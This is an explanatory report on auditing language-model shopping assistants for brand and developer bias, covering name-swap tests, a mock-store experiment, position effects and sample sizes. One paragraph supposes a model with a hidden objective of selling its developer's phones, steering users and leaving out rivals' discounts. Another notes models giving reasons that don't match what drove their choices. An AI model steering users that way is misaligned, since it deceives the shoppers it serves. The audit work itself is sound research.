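# Auditing the product recommendations of language-model shopping assistants for brand and developer bias

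## How language-model shopping assistants choose products

A language-model shopping assistant is a language model, along with any search tools attached to it, that recommends products or buys them for a user. General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini act as shopping assistants when someone asks them what to buy, as do the AI Overviews that Google shows with many of its search results. Researchers audit these systems from outside by systematically testing them with chosen inputs and inferring from the answers how they behave. They examine whether an assistant favours certain brands, or the products of the company that trained it, and why it might do so.

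Up to three companies are involved in each recommendation. The developer trains the model, the operator deploys it with instructions, and the seller lists the product. OpenAI is both the developer and operator of ChatGPT, whereas a retailer that puts someone else's model into its own app is only the operator.

Shopping is a small part of what people do with chatbots. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of product advice, reports that product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of conversations in the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use, from 2025. The audience-research firm SparkToro found an intention to buy in 6.9% of conversations that members of an opt-in panel had between January and October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*. Shopping,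 brands and local services were the main purpose of 5.3%. The share probably didn't triple, because the 2025 measurement counted a narrower category across ChatGPT's users worldwide, while SparkToro's panel is American and consists mostly of phone users. SparkToro also removed the 131 heaviest users before counting. OpenAI's monthly series, *Signals individual data* (2026), can't show whether shopping has grown, because it groups product questions with requests for facts and recipes. That whole category made up 20.2% of messages in September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*.

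ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the company figure in Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026), so even 2% is a lot of advice. Sales traceable to ChatGPT are much rarer. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* covers 973 online shops over the year to July 2025, and links from ChatGPT led to about 50,000 of their some 165 million purchases, or 0.03%. This undercounts ChatGPT's influence because the method credits only the last link a buyer clicked, so someone who takes the chatbot's advice and then finds the shop through Google counts as a Google customer.

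Assistants can now also complete purchases. In September 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users buy from US sellers on the marketplace Etsy without leaving the chat, with merchants paying a small fee per sale, according to CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool*. On November 13, 2026, the company added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, check out at shops with the customer's card. In early December it opened Dots to all Plus subscribers. The wallet works only in the United States so far, and Infobae notes that the user must approve each payment. Order volumes look low. The delivery and ride companies DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, and Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's rival agent.

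### One request, step by step

Take a user who types "which coffee machine should I buy?" and nothing else.

The model reads the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before it reads those six words. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to test shopping agents. Their prompt told the model that it was a personal shopping assistant, that the customer had stated no particular requirements, and that it should judge what would suit a typical person and select one product. Even this neutral-sounding text may affect the result. "A typical person" plausibly favours mainstream machines over unusual ones, and "one product" rules out a list. The prompt can also include facts about the user. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists saved memories and custom instructions among the things ChatGPT considers, so a person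 who once mentioned a tiny kitchen may see smaller machines.

Next the model may search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the request into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results, and may then send more specific queries. The user's approximate location and saved memories can also shape the queries. For a vegan in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants in that city. The coffee question might become "best espresso machines 2026" and then a comparison of two machines that appeared in the first results.

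The search returns pages, and the system places text from them in the model's input, a step called retrieval. The system can also retrieve catalogue entries, which come from merchants or data providers and list prices and descriptions in a fixed format. It retrieves much more than the user sees. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent shopping questions to an OpenAI model through the company's programming interface, the search returned 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three. We can't tell from the citations whether the other 34 or so pages influenced the answer.

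The model then weighs the information it has, without a scoring formula that an outsider could read. It writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its input and on the weights it learned in training. OpenAI lists price, reviews and ease of use as possible considerations, and says that price counts for more if the user states a budget. It also says that product results are separate from the ads it sells. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that a spokesperson gave a similar list for Dots without disclosing how much each consideration counts.

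Allouah and colleagues estimated how much each product feature affects an agent's choices by showing it pages of eight products with shuffled positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges. The three models they tested, all from 2025, generally favored lower prices and higher ratings, but to very different degrees. The models also differed in how often they chose particular products. From the same set of fitness watches, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

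Finally, the assistant writes its answer, and assistants differ in how they word their answers as much as in content. In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the answers that recommended something, against 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It also called some product the best in 73% of them, while the other two did so in fewer than half. If the user selects a product, there may be several shops to choose from. OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks merchants on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller. The initial answer typically shows the price from the first merchant listed, which isn't always the lowest. An agent continues to the checkout and asks the user to approve the item and the total.

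### What the model remembers and what it looks up

With search off, the model can answer the coffee question only from parametric memory, which is what it learned in training, as opposed to text it is given or looks up. This memory has a cutoff date, so the model needs retrieval to find today's price or a machine launched last month.

But assistants that retrieve search results still use the model's memory. OpenAI says the inputs to product selection include responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results. Memory can also shape the search queries. If a model starts by searching for two brands from memory, it has narrowed the options before it retrieves any pages.

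One way to isolate the effect of web search is to ask the same question with search on and off. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of three search-capable assistants, asks each question ten times in each setting and subtracts the share of answers that name a brand without search from the share that name it with search. If a brand appeared in nine of ten answers without search and six of ten with it, the effect of search would be minus 30 percentage points.

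*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that models sometimes did not recommend brands that they could describe when asked directly. Stating the customer's goals and constraints could bring omitted brands into the answer. So "which coffee machine should I buy?" and "which coffee machine should I buy for a small flat, under $150?" may produce different brands, and a brand's absence from the first answer is weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

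### Why the same request brings different answers

Two people who type the same request can get different recommendations because their saved memories or locations differ. The recommendations can also change when one person asks twice, because the model's wording is partly random and the search results may have changed in between.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how large this variation is. They entered each of 117 real shopping questions three times into the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and Google Search, typically a couple of hours apart. For the two chatbots, they used a fresh browser profile and no account each time, so neither memory nor chat history could explain a change. They compared the recommended products using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number of distinct products across the two. For example, two lists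 of five products with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

| System | Mean overlap between repeats of the same question |
| --- | --- |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 |

The overlap between ChatGPT's repeated answers is like that of two lists of five products with only one or two in common. These answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" counted as two products. Still, one answer is very weak evidence of what an assistant tends to recommend, so an audit has to repeat its questions many times to identify a tendency.

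Updating the model can also change which products an assistant chooses. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. Audit results can also depend on whether the auditor uses the consumer website or the programming interface.

### Where a skew can enter

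A skew is a measured departure of recommendations from a stated baseline, whatever its cause. It can enter at five places along the route from training to purchase:

- Training data: people write far more about some coffee machines than about others, and the model learns the names it meets most often best.
- Later training by the developer: OpenAI trained the model behind a 2025 shopping feature to read "trusted sites", as OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) puts it, so whatever counts as trusted affects which products come up.
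- The operator's instructions, since a system prompt can tell the model to put certain products first, including those whose sellers pay for it.
- The retailer's ordering and badges: in the experiments of Allouah and colleagues, all three models favoured the top row, and an endorsement from the store helped a product while a "Sponsored" tag hurt it.
- The seller's page, which a company can rewrite so that language models cite it or rank it higher, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO).

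### Skew, bias and objective

Whether an assistant's choices are skewed depends on the baseline. Suppose an assistant chooses among ten equally good, equally priced coffee machines and picks one particular machine 40% of the time. That is a large skew compared with an even split of 10% each, but it is no skew compared with market share if 40% of buyers choose that machine.

Brand popularity bias is the tendency to recommend better-known brands more often. An assistant has this bias if, for example, it names a famous coffee brand in most of its answers, a moderately known one in some and an obscure one in almost none. *The Popular Get More Popular* measures the bias as the slope of the line relating a brand's popularity (the logarithm of its monthly Google searches) to the share of answers that mention it. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* finds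 a different skew for cordless drills and hiking jackets, where models tended towards premium brands and neglected mass-market ones.

Such a slope may arise simply because famous machines are better. Brand familiarity bias is narrower. It means that a model ranks a product higher because it recognizes the brand name, with the page otherwise unchanged. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models sets of ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. An even split would give each product 10% of the recommendations, but the models never recommended an invented brand. That baseline is debatable, since a shopper who knew nothing else might sensibly prefer a company that has existed for years, but the name clearly determined the choice.

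Developer bias is a model's tendency to favour products of the company that trained it. Gemini would show developer bias if it recommended Google's Pixel phones more often than equally suitable rivals, and more often than other companies' models did in the same test. The term describes the pattern of choices, whatever the cause. For example, the training data might contain a lot of praise for the Pixel, or the system prompt might include an instruction to recommend it.

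An objective is a goal that a model's choices serve across varied situations, as distinct from an association, a habit or an instruction. A model with the objective of selling Google's phones would recommend the Pixel when asked for a phone, but it might also talk a user out of repairing an old Samsung, or leave a rival's discount out of a comparison. It should keep doing so after the operator removes any instruction to promote Google, and after the brand name is removed from the listing, provided the model can still work out whose phone it is. If the model only had an association with the word "Pixel", there would be no reason to expect it to advise against the repair, and its preference for the phone should weaken once the word is gone.

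## How audits measure a preference for a brand

Recommendations are skewed only relative to a baseline, so an auditor has to choose one before saying that an assistant prefers a brand. Most audits of shopping assistants use one of three baselines: equal shares among identical offers, equal rank for equal content, or the rank that outside measures of quality would justify.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is an equal share of the choices for each product, which *Incumbent Advantage* used for its ten skincare products. It assumes that a brand name tells a shopper nothing useful, which is doubtful for skincare, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. Also, when nothing but the name separates the products, a model with a very slight preference for one name may pick it every time. The preference in that study was consistent but not strong. The real brand won all 670 trials,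 but an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time.

An auditor can change the brand name on one product page and check whether the page keeps its place in the model's ranking. *The Popular Get More Popular* uses this criterion, equal rank at equal content, to define fairness. The competing offers don't have to be identical, so the auditor can use real pages. The test's weakness is its assumption that the brand name can be cleanly separated from the content. A running-shoe page is full of technology names and model codes, and may make no sense under another company's name. The study found signs that models penalise such mismatches, so part of a fall in rank may come from the incoherence. The study also acknowledges that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. If so, a model that treats the name as evidence of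 quality isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The third baseline addresses that objection by using a measure of product quality. An auditor could compare the assistant's ranking of coffee machines with a ranking based on a consumer magazine's laboratory tests. This works only if the tests measure what the user cares about, and only for products that someone has tested. Buyer ratings cover far more products, but people may rate a machine higher because they like the brand, which would build the bias into the baseline.

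Researchers often use human behaviour as the outside standard. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, compared what affects a model's choice of hotel with what earlier research found about travellers. Guest rating and price mattered most for both. Environmental certification affected the models' choices more than it affects people's, and whether the management replies to reviews had no effect on the models. It's hard to call these differences errors.

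*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on consumer choices and reports that they were more susceptible than humans on every dimension it measured, often by a factor of three to ten. But those dimensions include price and ratings. When ratings were equal, some models chose the cheaper product almost every time, as a careful shopper would. Auditors can use a human baseline to show that models shop differently from people, but they still have to argue separately that the models shop worse.

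Suppose an assistant ranks a famous coffee machine first out of five. When the name on its product page is replaced with an invented one, the machine drops to second, so the real name raised it one place. If laboratory tests rank the machine third, the name doesn't explain the remaining one-place difference. The page might have persuasive wording, or the model might give more weight to price than the tests do.

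### The name-swap test, step by step

Auditors cannot rely on a model's own explanation of why it chose a product. Baig and colleagues compared the reasons that models gave with the features that actually affected their choices, and found that the two matched only partly. List position and the number of reviews influenced the choices, but the explanations didn't mention them. The explanations also cited the hotel's brand much more often than its small effect warranted.

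The name-swap test avoids this problem by changing the brand name and observing the effect. It comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers changed the name on a résumé and compared employers' responses.

1. Fix the pages. *The Popular Get More Popular* gave models five product pages per question, close to the number of sources that two of the assistants typically cited. In a trial run, four models ranked the real pages, and the researchers picked as their target the page with an average rank closest to third. A page that already ranks first can't rise, so a middling one is more informative.
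2. Change the name, and only the name. The researchers turned the target page into a template with a placeholder for every brand name, product name, technology, code and web address. They then filled the placeholders in different ways, including with the original names, those of a better-known brand, and invented ones. An invented name needs checking too. For *Incumbent Advantage*, the researchers searched the web for each candidate and tested whether the models recognised it, which left 36 usable names.
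3. Randomise the order of the offers. With two products, the auditor can run both orders equally often. Five products have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so larger tests draw orders at random.
4. Repeat each version many times, in fresh conversations.
5. Compare the versions. If the page averages third place under its real name and fourth under an invented one, the name swap has cost it one position.

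Only the name on the page changed, so the name caused the difference in rank. The test can't show whether that effect comes from an association or an objective.

### Why order and repetition matter

The order in which products are listed can make a model appear to prefer a brand when it doesn't. Suppose a model always picks the first of two coffee machines. If the auditor always lists the famous brand first, the model picks that brand in 100% of the trials, which looks like an overwhelming preference for it.

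Running both orders fixes this, but it can hide the model's habit of picking whatever comes first. The same model now picks the famous brand exactly half the time, so it seems to have compared the two machines and found them equally good when it hasn't compared them at all. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, warn about this problem for any test that infers preferences from choices. Auditors can avoid it by reporting how often the model picks the first option as well as how often it picks the brand.

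The rate at which a model chooses the first of two texts varies widely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments on whether models prefer text written by models. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B, an old open model from Meta, chose the first of two product descriptions in 92% of cases. In another, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, also an old model, chose the first of two film summaries in only 11% of cases. The rate can also vary when the same test is repeated. GPT-3.5 did one of the film comparisons twice on the same day and chose the first text in 11% of cases in one run and 49% in the other. An auditor who ran that comparison only once could have reported either a strong tendency to choose the second text or almost no tendency.

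Newer models also have order effects, though their size depends on the task. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools from short listings. When the listings were identical, two small OpenAI models chose the first-listed tool 72 percentage points more often. In a related test with two neutral listings, Claude favoured the second, picking the first only 21% of the time. Order made no difference to the smallest OpenAI model when a limit on what a tool covered decided the choice. But that model strongly favoured the second slot when a tool's listing included praise but gave a numeric limit too small for the request.

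Order effects are a problem for the name-swap test because they tend to be large when the listings give the model nothing else to decide by, and the auditor makes the offers identical to isolate the effect of the name.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, most models showed little position bias when choosing songs from randomly ordered lists, and humans showed more. Choosing a song by its title is quite different from choosing between matched products, so I don't expect the result to carry over directly to shopping.

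### The ACES sandbox

The most detailed public measurements of what influences a shopping agent's choice come from ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock store that Allouah and colleagues built in 2025. The agent opens the store, receives a screenshot of a results page, and puts one product in the cart. The page shows eight products in two rows of four, with all the information the agent needs to choose, and there are no separate product pages.

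The researchers took real Amazon listings from eight categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. For each category they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the eight positions, randomly changing prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigning three tags, "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the store) and "Only X Remaining". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose products from these pages. After exclusions, between 3,756 and 3,953 choices remained for each model.

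Because the changes were random, good products were no more likely than bad ones to get a tag. So if products with the "Overall Pick" tag sell better in this store, the tag is the cause, whereas in a real shop they might sell better because they are better products.

### The conditional logit model

With so many features changing at once, the researchers needed a statistical model to separate their effects. They used a conditional logit, a standard tool in economics for choices from a fixed set of options. It gives every product on the page a score:

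V = position effect + tag effects + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + θ

The position effect depends on the product's row and column, and is measured relative to the bottom row and the fourth column. Each tag the product carries adds its own coefficient. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how strongly the agent responds to price, rating and reviews. Because the model uses the natural logarithm ("ln") of price, a 10% price rise has the same effect on a cheap product as on an expensive one. The last term, θ, is a constant for each product that captures the effect of everything about it that the experiment didn't vary.

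The model assumes that the agent picks the product with the highest total of V and a random term. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing product j is:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_8)]

The exponential of a coefficient therefore multiplies a product's odds. If GPT-4.1 chooses a product 10% of the time, the product's odds are 0.10 to 0.90. The coefficient for "Sponsored" is −0.248, and exp(−0.248) is 0.780. With that tag, the odds become 0.078 to 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.90), or 8.0%. The coefficient for "Overall Pick" is 0.802, and exp(0.802) is 2.23, so that tag raises the probability to 0.223 / (0.223 + 0.90), or 19.9%.

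The other two models moved in the same direction. From the same 10% start, "Sponsored" lowered the product to 8.9% under Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.9% under Gemini 2.5 Flash, while "Overall Pick" raised it to 24.3% and 42.6%. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and a modest negative effect on Gemini. Because the test holds position fixed, and advertisers mainly pay for a better position, the "Sponsored" result doesn't mean that advertising backfires.

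An extra 0.1 stars raised the same product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 15.4% with Claude, 16.0% with Gemini and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. The price coefficients ran from −1.6 to −2.2, broadly similar to human shoppers' responses to the prices of individual products. For GPT-4.1, a 10% price rise would lower the product's chance from 10% to about 8.7%, a smaller drop than the "Sponsored" tag caused.

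The important term for brand preference is θ, which combines the effects of the brand name, photo, title and product features. ACES can measure whether an agent chooses a particular Fitbit more often than its price and rating would predict, but it can't separate the effect of the word "Fitbit" from the rest of θ. A name-swap test can measure how much of the preference comes from the name.

### Position on the page

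The coefficients also imply how often each model would choose a product in each position if all eight products were identical. An even split would give every position 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
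| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but no one position was best for all of them. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner, while Claude would choose a product there less often than if its choices were spread evenly across positions. An audit that always put a famous brand in the top left would therefore find a much stronger brand preference in GPT-4.1 than in Claude, even if brand had no effect on either model's choices.

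Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially reduce these effects. Telling them to also prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. The bias also appeared when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of product data. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini favoured the third. Auditors therefore have to randomise product positions, because instructions don't eliminate the bias.

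Position effects may be smaller in assistants that reason at length before answering. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models and switched off optional reasoning because they expected shopping agents to need to respond quickly. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. An audit should therefore report the reasoning setting along with the model's name.

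### Missing the better of two identical products

ACES also included tests with a right answer, in which all eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Failures when one product was 1% cheaper | Failures when one was 10% cheaper | Failures when one rated 0.1 stars higher |
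| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated product about four times as often as its predecessor. Models followed explicit instructions much more reliably. When the user named a budget, a colour or a brand, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, 3.8% of the time.

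These failures matter for brand audits because they can look like a preference for a brand. Suppose GPT-4o chooses a famous brand over a rival rated 0.1 stars higher. It might prefer the brand, but it also failed to choose the product with the same 0.1-star advantage in most trials where the products did not differ in brand. An auditor needs such trials as a control before attributing the choice to the brand name.

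Allouah and colleagues have since presented results on a poster that names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As before, position effects differ between models, a "Sponsored" label makes a product less likely to be chosen, the store's endorsement makes it more likely, and agents prefer cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products. The poster gives no coefficients for these models, so the figures above remain measurements of 2025 models. The effect sizes may well have changed, since a single update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preferred row.

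### Other ways to express a preference

Researchers express the size of a brand preference in several ways, and the numbers aren't interchangeable.

The ratio of actual to fair share is how often the model picks a brand divided by how often it would if it picked every product equally often. *Incumbent Advantage* calls this the Incumbent Advantage Index. A brand picked 30% of the time from ten products scores 3. The maximum score is the number of products, so a 4 shows a moderate preference in a set of ten, but in a set of four it means the model always picks that brand.

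Change in rank is a suitable measure for assistants that return an ordered list. It uses more of the answer than recording only the top choice, because it also counts changes lower in the list, such as a fall from second to fourth. But it gives every one-place drop the same weight, although falling from first to second probably loses a seller far more sales than falling from fourth to fifth, particularly if an agent buys only the top product.

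*The Popular Get More Popular* uses the slope of mentions on popularity, which describes a whole market. A slope of 1 means that a brand with ten times the monthly Google searches of another appears in one more answer per hundred. At a slope of 3, a brand with 100,000 searches would appear in about six more answers per hundred than one with 1,000. The study counts only brands that at least one assistant mentioned five times or more. This excludes obscure brands that the assistants never mention, which probably makes the slope look flatter than it is.

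Baig and colleagues use the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of a recommendation when one feature changes and all the others vary at random. The twelve models they tested chose among five invented hotels, so each hotel would be recommended 20% of the time if the choice were random. A top guest rating raised the probability of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, a high price lowered it by 30.0, and belonging to a hotel chain lowered it by 1.8. These effects are averages over the hotels, travellers and prompts in the experiment, and they can hide differences among them. For example, the chain penalty was largest for an environmentally conscious couple and disappeared for a business traveller.

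All of these measures can reach or approach their maximum when a preference decides nearly every choice. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this by measuring preferences in terms of price. They show a model two matched products, add a promotional sentence to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The price premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. In six of the conditions they tested, the product with the added sentence won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so the effects looked about equally strong, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

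Audits can also express the effect of a brand name as a price difference. In *Incumbent Advantage*, an invented skincare brand needed a price about 7.3% lower to win half the time. The same method works for list position. In the study by Baig and colleagues, being listed first was worth about $12 a night to a hotel on average. In ACES, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is specific to a model, prompt and set of products, and doesn't measure what a real customer would pay.

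### How many trials an audit needs

Suppose an assistant chooses among four equally good coffee machines and picks one brand 30% of the time, where chance would give 25%. In 20 trials, that is six choices instead of five. A model with no preference would pick that brand at least six times in about 38% of such 20-trial audits, so the result is little evidence of a preference.

The random error in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, n. If the true rate is 25%, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), or 0.433/√n. By the usual convention, a result counts as distinguishable from chance if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors away. A gap of 0.05 reaches that point when:

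1.96 × 0.433 / √n = 0.05, so n ≈ 288

But 288 trials aren't really enough. If the assistant's true rate is 30%, its measured rate will fall below 30% about half the time, and the audit will then miss the preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor has to allow for random error around the 30% as well:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / 0.05]² ≈ 610

A name-swap test needs more trials because it compares two measured rates instead of one with a known 25%. Distinguishing a 30% rate under the real name from a 25% rate under an invented one takes about 1,250 trials per name. Large effects need far fewer. The 20 to 30 repetitions per condition in *Incumbent Advantage* were enough to distinguish 100% from 10%, but would be far too few to detect a five-point gap.

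These figures assume that every trial is independent, but repeats of the same question usually aren't. If a model favours a brand for one question about coffee machines, asking it 610 times gives a precise estimate for that question but little information about coffee machines in general. A standard correction multiplies the required number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per question and r is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 610 trials to about 2,260, or 226 questions asked ten times each.

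*The Popular Get More Popular* treats each question as the unit of evidence, so it calculates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together. Buecheler and colleagues sample pairs of products in the same way. Although they ran 113,472 trials, they used only six pairs in each category, and they caution that their margins of error may be too narrow.

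## Preference for well-known brands

A model can have brand popularity bias (recommending brands more often the better known they are) without brand familiarity bias (ranking a page higher because the model recognises the brand name), or the reverse. For example, it might rank pages lower whenever it doesn't recognise the brand, but treat all the brands it does recognise alike.

In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) asked four models to fill in blanks in sentences about brands. Some sentences named the brand, such as one about shoes from "Nike (a global brand)", and the model chose "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright" to describe them. Other sentences supplied the adjective and left the brand blank. GPT-4o and three small open models all tended to pair global brands with praise and local brands with criticism. The correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.49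 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Name recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern mostly got stronger when the sentences contained only the words "global brand" and "local brand". For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.14 with names to 0.39 without them in one direction of the test, and from 0.06 to 0.57 in the other. When the user mentioned their country, the preference reversed, and three of the four models recommended a local brand over an equally priced global one 75% to 85% of the time, although GPT-4o still chose the global brand for electronics in 98% of cases. These were 2024 models choosing between labels, so the numbers are a poor guide to shopping today.

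Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven models for investment advice in thousands of scenarios and measured how concentrated the recommendations were. They used the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally often and close to 1 if a few products receive nearly all the recommendations. The index averaged more than 0.9, with Apple and Microsoft shares among the most recommended products, and instructions meant to reduce the bias didn't remove it. However, an even split is a strange baseline for shares, since an ordinary index fund also puts far more money into Apple than into a small company.

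### Which brands get mentioned, and which get picked

Study 1 of *The Popular Get More Popular* is closer to real shopping. The researchers derived 80 questions from Italians' Google searches about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. On October 14, 2026, they put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar ten times with web search and ten times without. They then repeated the procedure with each of three short descriptions of the buyer, such as a parent who wants to spend as little as possible, which brought the total to 19,200 answers.

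The researchers ranked 1,176 brands by how often Italians search for them and divided them into fifths. With search on, the assistants mentioned and cited brands in the top fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. This ratio would be 1 if popularity made no difference and 5 if the top fifth received every mention, so the top fifth received very roughly 30% to 55% of the mentions.

Web search didn't reduce the bias overall. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. But the effect varied by category. Web search made the bias much stronger in insurance for GPT and Perplexity, but weaker in travel for GPT and in sport for Perplexity.

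Search may do little for small brands because the model often names famous ones in its first query, before it has seen any web page. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT mentioned were already in that query, compared with 7% of the least popular. The gap was much smaller in insurance, at 8% compared with 1%.

Describing the buyer reduced the bias a little. The slope was 0.98 without a description and between 0.80 and 0.89 with one, although one of the three reductions was too small to distinguish from chance. A plausible explanation is that the buyer's budget and situation give the model reasons besides fame to choose a brand.

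The slope probably overstates favouritism. The study calculates each brand's mention rate over all the questions in a sector, so a company that sells shoes, rackets and gym clothes can appear in answers to more questions than a treadmill maker. The company with the wider range probably also gets more Google searches.

Models also don't always pick the brand they mention most. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The most common answer was Nike when Parikh asked them to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then followed up with "Which one would you pick?" The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller brand with a specialist following. For example, it changed from Chrome to Firefox, from Walmart to Aldi, and from Starbucks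 coffee to Stumptown.

The brand that a model gave when simply asked to name one appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time. When that brand was on the list, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list. Being well known therefore helps a brand get onto the list but gives it very little advantage in the final choice. An audit that counts mentions will tend to overstate the market leader's advantage with an agent that buys a single product.

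Parikh also looked for when this taste appears in training, using three series of open models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage. The main shift came during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. That stage raised the probability of picking the specialist brand over the leader by 11 to 24 percentage points, though in one series the shift appeared a stage later when measured by sampling answers. The training pairs contained almost no brands. In one series's 260,000 pairs, the preferred answer named the brand the model later favoured three times. The same stage also moved models from ketchup to pesto when they were asked to choose a sauce. Parikh suspects that the models absorb a general taste from the other models that judge the pairs, but hasn't established this.

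### What a known name does for a product page

Study 2 of *The Popular Get More Popular* tested brand familiarity by swapping names. For 24 of the questions, the three models from Study 1 and DeepSeek V3.2 each ranked five product pages with web search off. The researchers changed only the names on one page. On the running-shoe question, for example, they also presented an ASICS page as a Nike page, a Mizuno page, and a page from an invented brand called Kervino.

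| Names on the page | Average rank out of five |
| --- | --- |
| True brand, true product | 3.21 |
| True brand, invented product | 3.35 |
| Better-known real brand, invented product | 3.41 |
| Less-known real brand, invented product | 3.46 |
| Invented brand, invented product | 3.65 |

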